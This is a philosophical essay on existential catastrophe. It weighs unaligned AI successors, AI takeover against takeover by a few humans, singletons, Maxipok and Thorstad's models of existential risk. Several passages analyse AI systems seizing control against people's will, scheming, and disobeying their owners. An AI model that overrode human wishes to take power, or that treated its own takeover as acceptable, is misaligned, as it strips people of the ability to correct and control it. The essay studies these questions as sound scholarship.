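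A superintelligence that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might then build a civilisation of its own. Greaves writes that, from an impartial point of view, the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by AI as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe, provided that the AI was also intelligent and sentient. Even replacement by an AI with no feelings might not be a catastrophe in this sense, if the AI created many other beings with good lives.

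*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a fairly hopeful view of AIs that do not share human preferences. Its author suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, since octopuses and humans probably both have it although their last common ancestor was a very simple creature that lived more than 530 million years ago. Because developers train AIs largely on human writing, the author also expects even unaligned AIs to have aims closer to ours than a "paperclip maximiser" would, a stock example of a machine that wants to turn everything into paperclips. The author adds that even a paperclip maximiser might enjoy its work, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches.

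The author is also less hopeful than most about a future under human control, because few people want to maximise total wellbeing. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and when they bring other conscious creatures into existence, it is usually to use them, for example as food. An AI civilisation might easily produce as much wellbeing. The author concludes that on the total view, work to make AIs share human preferences could be roughly neutral, though it would clearly benefit people alive today.

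In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. If the future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must lead to a future worth at least 90.

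Christiano guessed that what unaligned AIs did in pursuit of their own goals would recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by failing to align them. He was very unsure, and thought that further work might move the figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent. If it is a quarter, a takeover reduces the future's expected value from 100 to 25. Under Greaves's formula, this 75 per cent loss is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5, but not if α is 0.9.

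An average of 25 could combine very different outcomes. If one unaligned AI in four would create a future worth 100 and the other three would create nothing of value, it would matter a great deal which one took over.

### Good treatment and good aims

Christiano also warned against confusing an AI that deserves our moral concern with one whose aims are good. A conscious AI might be entitled to decent treatment and still make terrible use of the galaxy. People who are happy to leave the universe to AI tend to imagine it as humanity's child. He thought an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe and maximising its own strange equivalent of profit, was as realistic a picture. Companies could also make AIs that are extremely good at winning sympathy, which might make people who objected to giving them power look cruel.

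A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the idea that economic production would create most of the beings who matter. Wellbeing that arises as a by-product of production may be tiny compared with what deliberate effort could achieve. Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of value as a by-product, but 1,000 units when used to create the best possible lives. If people devoted 1 per cent of their resources to creating such lives, their future would be worth about 11 units of value per unit of resources. An AI civilisation that devoted nothing to this would be worth 1, a loss of 91 per cent. One that devoted half a per cent would be worth about 6, a loss of 45 per cent.

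The disagreement is then about how altruistic each civilisation would be. The Forum post suggests that AIs trained on human writing could be as altruistic as people, or more so. This is possible, but an AI's ability to describe human values is weak evidence that it wants to promote them.

Intelligence alone might not give an AI good aims either. Carlsmith gives the example of a machine programmed to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it will get better at losing, and learning what people mean by "right" and "good" will not make it start trying to win. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents will converge on cooperation because it benefits them. But he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that convergence when the AI is much stronger than the people it might cooperate with.

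Doubts about consciousness lower the expected value further. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a group of AIs is not conscious, and they would create no other conscious beings, the expected wellbeing in their future is half what it would be if they were certainly conscious. The future could also be worse than an empty universe. An AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that felt pain, if pain made them do their jobs better.

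A takeover is evidence about an AI's aims, because an AI that seizes power from unwilling people has shown that it will override their wishes to get what it wants. The average AI that takes over may therefore be a worse successor than the average unaligned AI. If so, estimates of how good unaligned AIs would be as successors are too optimistic for the ones that take over.

### Keeping the choice open

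Christiano would prefer to build an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later, but an AI that has taken control is unlikely to give it back.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an AI would create a future worth 100, and a 60 per cent chance that it would create one worth nothing. A future under human control would be worth 70. Handing control to the AI now has an expected value of 40. If people first find out which future the AI would create, and hand over control only if it would create the good one, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82.

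For a similar reason, Carlsmith limits his sixth premise to disempowerment that people did not intend. He thinks sharing power with AIs might be the right path, and that some AIs may have just claims to political rights. But he wants people to choose that path with a full understanding of what they are doing.

The option to hand over control is valuable only if people would use it well. In the example, if they would keep control whatever they learned, the expected value is 70 instead of 82. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects people to use the option badly, and argues that they should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their minds in response to good arguments. Before that, people would need strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming, were good at philosophy, and had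 made sound decisions in less important roles, such as running a company.

The argument assumes that humans would make poor use of the future. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future left to ordinary human decisions would be less than a tenth as good as one guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise future would be less than a tenth as good as one that fully realised the correct values. On these figures, a future under human control would achieve less than 1 per cent of what was possible. If so, a promise never to hand over power could itself forfeit most of humanity's potential, and a takeover by an ordinary unaligned AI might destroy little of value, because humans would have wasted most of that potential anyway.

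These figures are guesses, and they assume that nearly right values achieve almost nothing. Also, if an AI reached moral conclusions that most philosophers rejected, people would have to judge whether it had discovered something or was merely persuasive. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers who cannot settle a question themselves may be poor judges of whether an AI has settled it.

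The option-value argument for human control depends on people still being able to correct their mistakes, not on their current preferences being good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that people should align AI with human preferences at all, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. If an AI obeyed one sadist forever, people could no longer correct their mistakes.

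### Three views of extinction by superintelligence

In these arguments, how bad a takeover would be depends mainly on its effect on the value of the whole future. Many people would say instead that a superintelligence killing everyone would be terrible because of the deaths themselves. In a 2025 paper, Torres sorts the possible views by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

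According to equivalence views, human extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. If a superintelligence kills eight billion people, the extinction is as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. If the superintelligence instead persuades everyone, by honest argument, to have no children, and the last people die of old age about 120 years later, then nothing bad has necessarily happened on an equivalence view.

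On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what never happens afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second war was worse than the first by much more than the first was worse than peace, because only the second ends human history. People who agree may be thinking of the happiness of future generations, unfinished projects such as science, or the loss of art and friendship. On these views, extinction through universal childlessness would be a great loss even if nobody had been forced into it.

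Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, for example because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to nature. They rarely support killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. Most pro-extinctionists would therefore condemn a superintelligence for killing everyone, but would still think the world was better without people.

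Torres favours an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and doubts that superintelligence threatens to kill everyone. But on the equivalence view, extinction could still be the worst disaster in history. It could also be worse than its death toll suggests, because the last generation could not comfort one another by saying, as people often do, that it is not the end of the world.

These views differ on how much AI successors matter. On an equivalence view, a flourishing AI civilisation would do nothing to make up for the deaths of eight billion people, while on the total view it could make up for them many times over. Someone who holds a further-loss view because they care about human traditions might find no consolation in such a civilisation, since the machines might not keep those traditions alive.

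### What a singleton could prevent

A singleton created by agreement need not kill or conquer anyone, and it might protect the future's value. Bostrom lists several problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races, evolutionary competition that gradually removes what people care about, and a race to settle space. In Robin Hanson's model of such a race, settlers competing without a singleton burn up resources that everyone could have shared.

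Another problem on the list is extreme inequality, which could follow if a state, a small elite or even one person used a technological lead to take most of the world's resources. Bostrom observes that a singleton created before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly, so waiting to see who gains the lead could make the outcome less fair.

Bostrom's main worry is that a singleton exposes all of civilisation to a single point of failure. If each government has a 20 per cent chance of turning permanently bad, the chance that ten independent governments all do so is about one in ten million. With a singleton, the chance that the whole world has a permanently bad government is 20 per cent.

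However, the expected share of the world under bad government is 20 per cent in both cases. The difference lies in how governments affect one another. A bad government among many faces outside checks that a bad singleton would not, which favours having many governments. But any one of them could start a war that destroys the rest. If a divided world has a 30 per cent chance of destroying itself, and a singleton would cut that to 2 per cent, then the singleton offers the better chance of a good future as long as its chance of turning bad is below about 29 per cent.

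A singleton may also add layers of bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start the war it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop one from forming can be dangerous too.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Bostrom gave a more specific reason for wanting something close to a singleton. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they don't know how to uninvent things.

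Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can solve serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

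Bostrom's best-known illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. If one person in 100 million wanted to use such a weapon, a population of eight billion would include 80 such people. If each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be 55 per cent.

Other black balls would endanger the world through the actions of states. For example, a technology that gave a great advantage to whichever side struck first might tempt cautious governments to attack.

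Bostrom's remedies are very thorough policing, which would need surveillance of nearly everyone, and a global authority strong enough to make states cooperate. Together, these would provide most of the powers of a singleton and most of what a tyrant needs to stay in power, a danger Bostrom acknowledged. He did not claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

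The hypothesis does not show that a singleton would prevent more existential catastrophes than it caused. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for more than a decade, but humanity could recover from either. Narrower remedies might also work against some black balls. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments can limit their spread without watching everyone. The case for a singleton is strongest if a weapon is cheap and easy to hide, and nobody can find a defence against it.

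### Takeover by an AI and takeover by a few people

*Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates existential risks from human decisions about AI from those posed by a misaligned AI seeking power. Carlsmith leaves the first kind out of his 5 per cent estimate. But if a few people with obedient AIs took over permanently, nearly everyone alive would lose control just as they would if the AIs themselves took over.

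Humanity would be more likely to survive a human takeover than an AI takeover. Rulers usually want subjects, and they have friends and families, while an AI may have no use for humans. Human rulers also enjoy music, fall in love and feel pain, so at least some of what they wanted would probably be worth having. They or their heirs might become more generous once they felt secure.

But people who take over the world are unlikely to be typical, because the attempt would favour the ambitious and ruthless. People also sometimes want their enemies to suffer, whereas an AI that cared only about its own project would not. Developers at least try to train AIs to be honest and considerate, and Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer the decisions of a more coherent version of Claude to those of most presidents. But that judgement is about an AI that people had chosen to trust. If an AI took over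 against their will, its training must have failed in some important way.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking of a human dictatorship and an unaligned AI. On the figures used earlier, a dictatorship with a 30 per cent chance of being overthrown has an expected value of 31.4, compared with 25 for an unaligned AI based on Christiano's guess. If the chance of overthrow were 20 per cent, the dictatorship's expected value would fall to 21.6, making the AI the better prospect, though both would still be very bad.

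The comparison between an AI takeover and a human one matters in practice because the precautions against them can conflict. An AI that obeys every order from its owners is less likely to take over, but it would also help its owners take over if they told it to. An AI that refuses to help with a coup makes a human takeover harder, but it has to be able to disobey people, and they have to trust its judgement about when to disobey.

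### Which outcomes would be catastrophes?

The table below applies three definitions of existential catastrophe to a range of outcomes. The first is the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, which is how RAND's report to Congress uses "existential". The second is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The third is Greaves's formula for the loss of expected value, which gives the same result at α = 0.5 and α = 0.9 unless the table notes otherwise.

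The values are illustrative, on a scale where a free and flourishing human civilisation is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. Each outcome is permanent and its value is certain, so a definition based on the value actually lost would agree with the last column. The definitions disagree about every outcome in which people survive in a very poor future and both outcomes in which conscious AIs replace them. An outcome marked "No" may still be unacceptable, since conscious AIs might flourish after killing everyone.

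| Outcome | Are humans extinct? | Who has control? | Value | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | End of intelligent, sentient life | Loss of most expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic world government lets people flourish | No | Humans | 95 | No | No | No |
| People stay in charge but waste the future | No | Humans | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| A few people rule everyone else for ever | No | A few humans | 2 | No | No | Yes |
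| An AI singleton protects people, who flourish | No | AI | 90 | No | No | No |
| An AI spares a few million people and creates nothing else of value | No | AI | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Conscious AIs replace people and flourish | Yes | AI | 90 | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious AIs replace people and achieve much less | Yes | AI | 25 | Yes | No | Yes at α = 0.5, no at α = 0.9 |
| AIs without feelings replace people and create nothing of value | Yes | AI | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
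| Everyone chooses to have no children, and no successors follow | Yes | Humans, until the end | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

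## Should avoiding existential catastrophe come before every other long-term aim?

A permanent tyranny could destroy almost all of the future's value, while an equally permanent but clumsy world government might reduce it by a twentieth. Only the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom has argued that people who want to do good impartially, giving future people the same weight as those alive today, should focus on preventing losses as large as the tyranny's. MacAskill objects that smaller losses can matter more. Thorstad doubts that preventing catastrophes is worth as much as Bostrom thinks, particularly if the risk is high.

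### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with what is lost by delaying space settlement. By his rough figures, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. If minds can run on computers, the figure is about 10^29 lives a second.

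Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically affect last for years or decades. If a settled civilisation would flourish for a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose 1 per cent of its value. Raising the chance that it never comes into being by one percentage point would cause the same expected loss.

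The argument does not require utilitarianism. It also works on views that value friendship, beauty or good character, as long as the value of each life counts in full no matter how many other people exist or when that life is lived.

The case for giving it priority is weaker on a person-affecting view. In 2003, sudden extinction would have deprived about six billion people of an average of perhaps 40 years of life each. Bostrom considered that comparable to the toll of poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that if people now alive might survive long enough to share in an enormously better future, they have a reason to want it soon, since many would die of old age waiting for it.

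Bostrom took up that complication in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers the interests of existing people. He finds it plausible that their life expectancy would be higher if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions about misaligned AI. Someone with 40 years left might instead have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 90 per cent chance of dying in the attempt, that person would have 100 years left on average, more than if it were never built. The choice between building it now and waiting for it to become safer is closer. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's conclusion differs from Bostrom's earlier one largely because of whose lives it counts. On the total view, the possible loss of all future generations still outweighs a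 delay of decades.

### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned the argument into a rule called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He estimated that even if nobody ever left Earth, a population of a billion lasting another billion years would amount to about 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

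Maxipok treats all outcomes short of catastrophe as equally OK. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a case where this gives the wrong answer. In their example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also make the world less diverse and permanently more authoritarian, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at every later time.

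To analyse such cases, MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if somebody acts. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the gain from acting is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term after it is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

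| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value of the future if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Strong world government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so creating it would make the future worse in expectation. Under maxipok, it would still be the right choice, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent.

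The answer depends on the risk of extinction, and the world government would be the better choice if that risk were above 5 per cent. It also depends on how large a loss must be to count as existential. Under Greaves's formula with α at 0.9, a government that wasted 80 per cent of the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe. Following maxipok would then mean choosing a future worth 0.2 over one with an expected value of 0.99.

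### The assumption of Dichotomy

Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures like the world government's hardly ever occurred. It would be justified under an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which is that possible futures cluster at either near-zero or very high value, with few in between, and that nothing anyone does can move a future out of those clusters. If the differences within each cluster are also small, the only way to do much good is to make the high-value cluster more likely.

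How small the differences between good futures must be depends on how much anyone can reduce the risk. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0 and all the good futures are worth between 0.99 and 1. Moving from the worst good future to the best is then worth as much as reducing the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. For a campaigner who could reduce the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the differences between good futures could still matter more.

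A permanent dictator seems to be a counterexample to Dichotomy. A dictator could create a wonderful world or a terrible one, depending on their aims, but most would probably create something in between. Defenders of Dichotomy therefore need a reason to think that very few outcomes fall in between.

Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track", drawn towards it as passing objects are drawn in by a planet's gravity. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what was possible would go on to achieve 90 per cent or more, because its members would keep discovering and correcting their mistakes.

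Growing wealth might have a similar effect, because people's needs are limited but there may be no limit to the good they can do for others. Someone who spent 100 units on personal wants and the rest on doing good would give away half of an income of 200, and 99.99 per cent of an income of a million. In a sufficiently rich civilisation, even people with a weak wish to do good might devote nearly everything to it.

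MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may use their wealth to pursue the wrong things, such as building endless temples to a favourite god or collecting star systems as a hobby. Competition can also make wants unlimited. A person who wants only to be the richest in the world will stop once they succeed, but if millions of people want it, none of them can stop without falling behind. A dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Convergence is possible, but the argument for Dichotomy works only if it is nearly certain among civilisations that survive.

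### If there is a limit to how good things can get

Futures would also cluster if all good ones came close to a maximum value. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, with science advancing, wars replaced by bargaining, and nature restored. Few people would give that up for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. This suggests the utopia already has much of the value any future could have.

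But the maximum would have to lie within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it but far enough above the world's present state that the long-term future still offered much to gain.

A limit on total value also makes present choices depend on remote facts, such as how well ancient or alien civilisations fared. For example, let S be the total wellbeing in the universe, measured in common-sense utopias, and let its value be S/(S + 1), which can never reach 1. In an otherwise empty universe, ten utopias are worth only 1.8 times as much as one. If aliens already have a thousand, adding ten more is worth 9.9 times as much as adding one, almost as if there were no limit. Someone who believes in a limit might therefore still have reason to care how large and how good the future is.

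A limit on how *bad* things can get is much less plausible. Suppose that unless someone intervenes, the solar system will fill with beings in agony. A machine might painlessly end their world before the suffering starts, but if it fails, ten times as many will suffer. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the machine makes sense only if its chance of failure is below one in ten. However bad a future is, it seems adding enough suffering could always make it twice as bad.

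If goodness has a limit and badness does not, bad futures can range from slightly negative to almost unimaginably terrible, so they do not cluster near zero. People might then do the most good by making the worst futures less bad. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If filling one of them with happy people already brings the world close to the maximum, then filling all of them with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this reasoning might prefer extinction, which is not what Maxipok recommends.

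### If the best futures are far better than the rest

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", might be vastly better than almost any other. If pleasure were all that mattered, valorium might be the kind of computer that produced the most pleasure from each unit of energy. If it were a thousand times as good as what civilisations would otherwise make, a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

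This point should be judged by what future people are likely to do with matter. Considering every *possible* use exaggerates the point. Almost no arrangements of matter make a working car, but that is no reason to expect General Motors to fail at making one.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the intensity of the light or sound, and pleasure may work similarly. These could both be true, since holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby and still be enormously better than eating ice cream.

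Most people would also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. This suggests that they do not consider the best possible experience a thousand times better than those moments, though they may be unable to imagine it. Human beings did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether valorium would be so much better than everything else.

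They argue that even if it would be, groups with different values may divide the future between them. If the groups that wanted valorium controlled 30 per cent of the settled universe, the future would have about 30 per cent of its greatest possible value, which is neither close to zero nor close to the maximum. If there is an 80 per cent chance of reaching that future, raising their share to 31 per cent adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 of the greatest possible value in expectation, the same gain as cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points.

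This argument is strongest when there are few groups. If ten thousand groups each had an independent 30 per cent chance of using their territory well, the proportion that did so would nearly always be between 29 and 31 per cent. Surviving futures would then be about equally good, and changing one group's mind would hardly matter. But the groups would probably not be independent. They might rely on AI systems from the same developer, or have inherited the same laws about who owned space. Anyone who influenced those systems or laws could improve thousands of territories at once.

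Uncertainty is a further problem for Dichotomy. Someone who thinks futures may cluster, but may also spread out evenly, should give the middle some weight. A defender could answer that the possibility of extraordinarily good futures should dominate the decision, because more is at stake if it is true. But suppose you give a 10 per cent chance to the best uses of resources being 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, and a 1 per cent chance to their being 100,000 times as good. The less likely possibility contributes 1,000 to the expected value, and the more likely one only 100. An even wilder possibility may then outweigh both, and the calculation has no obvious place to stop.

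### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok might be right even without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually faded. Dictatorships fall and customs change, so perhaps the only lasting difference anyone can make is to whether civilisation survives.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, which is to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule would give people no reason to make AI share human values, because an AI that killed everybody could itself continue civilisation. They also reject the premise, because they think lock-in this century, through AI or the settlement of space, is at least as likely as extinction.

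They would therefore widen the goal from avoiding existential catastrophe to handling "grand challenges", which they define as events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The world government's 5 per cent loss is fifty times that threshold. They suggest, among other things, requiring governments to renew major treaties on space or the rights of digital minds, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI.

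Such measures can compete with reducing existential risk only if someone can predict their effects. Destroying a stockpile of bioweapons fairly clearly makes extinction less likely. It is much harder to know whether a particular clause in a space treaty would make the universe 0.1 per cent better or worse in a billion years. The case against Dichotomy shows that such valuable opportunities may exist, but not how often people could recognise them.

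### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some readers sympathetic to Maxipok replied that nobody should have expected it to be right every time. Bostrom had written that it was "at best" a rule of thumb, useful for deciding what to work on first, and that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if plausible futures varied continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter claim, that in the most important decisions any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing catastrophe. One exception refutes that claim, but a rule of thumb with many exceptions can still be worth using if it gives better results than the alternatives.

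This defence needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the bad lock-ins that people could predict and prevent would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. The United States and China could both promise not to end the world even if they had not settled which values should govern it.

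The defence works well for choosing between, say, pandemic prevention and an unrelated cause, but it is much weaker for decisions about creating a singleton. The same measure could then prevent extinction and permanently set the world's institutions, so its effect on the long-term trajectory is likely to be large. Bostrom himself allowed that it might be worth sacrificing some short-term welfare to make the long-term future slightly more efficient, a benefit that Maxipok does not count. Anyone who can estimate a world government's effects on both extinction risk and the long-term trajectory should compare them directly.

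### Thorstad's simple model

Bostrom's argument also assumes that preventing a catastrophe now secures a long future. Thorstad questions that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. The paper assumes, as most supporters of the argument do, that future people matter as much as present ones and that the right choice is the one with the greatest expected value.

The paper begins with a simple model due to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. In every century there is the same risk, r, that humanity goes extinct, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

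v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries if the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent a century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that someone can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and all that may follow. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, and the r cancels out, leaving

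f × v

Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the risk is. The cut saves two percentage points if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.2 points if it is 2 per cent, but the future it protects is worth five centuries in the first case and fifty in the second. Eliminating the risk for the whole century would be worth one century, which is a great deal but far less than the astronomical figures in Bostrom's argument.

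Many people who give priority to reducing existential risk also think the risk is very high. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six over the next hundred years. In the simple model, this pessimism does not strengthen their case, and it weakens their case if the cut in risk is a fixed number of percentage points. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20 per cent.

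Thorstad tries several changes to rescue the argument. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk of 20 per cent by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, and with the cube, 60.5. The figures are much greater when the risk is low, and with squared growth and a risk of 0.2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 centuries. If value does not grow, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

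*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how people behave. When extinction becomes more likely, people have less reason to invest in a distant future that may never come, and so less reason to invest in preventing extinction. The paper recommends binding international agreements, including on AI safety, to counteract this. Thorstad's result is about how much prevention is worth, so it would apply even to people who don't discount the future in this way.

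### A time of perils

The most promising way to reconcile high risk with a valuable future is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power. Those that survived would be relatively safe.

Thorstad models this with a risk of r for the next N centuries and a lower risk, s, in every century after that. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

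f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v × (1 − s) / s

The term before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is at most f × v. The rest of the gain comes from the improved chance of reaching the safe period.

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth 20 centuries in expectation (0.02 from this century and 19.98 from later ones). If the risk instead stayed at 20 per cent every century, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century, so assuming that the risk will fall makes the cut 200 times as valuable.

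The table shows how the result changes with the length of the perilous period and the risk that follows. Thorstad's own figures begin at two centuries, and the top row applies his formula to one. (For two centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the paper's text gives 160 centuries, but its table correctly gives 16.)

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% a century | 0.01% a century |
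|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk now has astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. For the first, it is worth giving up a lot to survive Saturday. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever they do on Saturday, and might do better to enjoy the day.

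A short time of perils also changes the effect of pessimism. If the danger lasts one century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries when the risk is 20 per cent, but only two when it is 2 per cent. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's 2022 post about the model, pointed out that such a cut raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk per century equals one divided by the number of centuries the danger lasts. For a danger lasting five centuries, that is 20 per cent, and below that level pessimism strengthens the case for acting.

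The model is also relevant to the dispute over Maxipok. If the risk per century is constant, making every future century 5 per cent better is worth a fifth of a century when that risk is 20 per cent, and about 50 centuries when it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. If the time of perils lasts one century and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, lowering the present risk by one percentage point is worth 10 centuries, and making the whole future 1 per cent better is worth eight. On these figures, neither aim clearly comes first, so the choice depends on which is easier to achieve.

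### Why the danger might pass

Someone who believes in a time of perils has to explain why future technology will not be more dangerous than today's. Thorstad examines several explanations and finds them weak. Humanity might become wiser, but rising standards of reasoning seem unlikely to cut the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. A hostile superintelligence or a carefully designed plague could probably reach settlers on Mars.

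Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic explanation is that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Some safety technologies are dangerous too, since a machine that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Governments may also spend too little on safety even when they can afford it, because each would rather let others pay.

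Other critics dispute the assumption of constant risk. They point out that a civilisation that has survived a long time was probably safer than it seemed. For example, suppose the risk per century is fixed at either 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the two are equally likely. After ten centuries of survival, the estimated risk per century should fall from about 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

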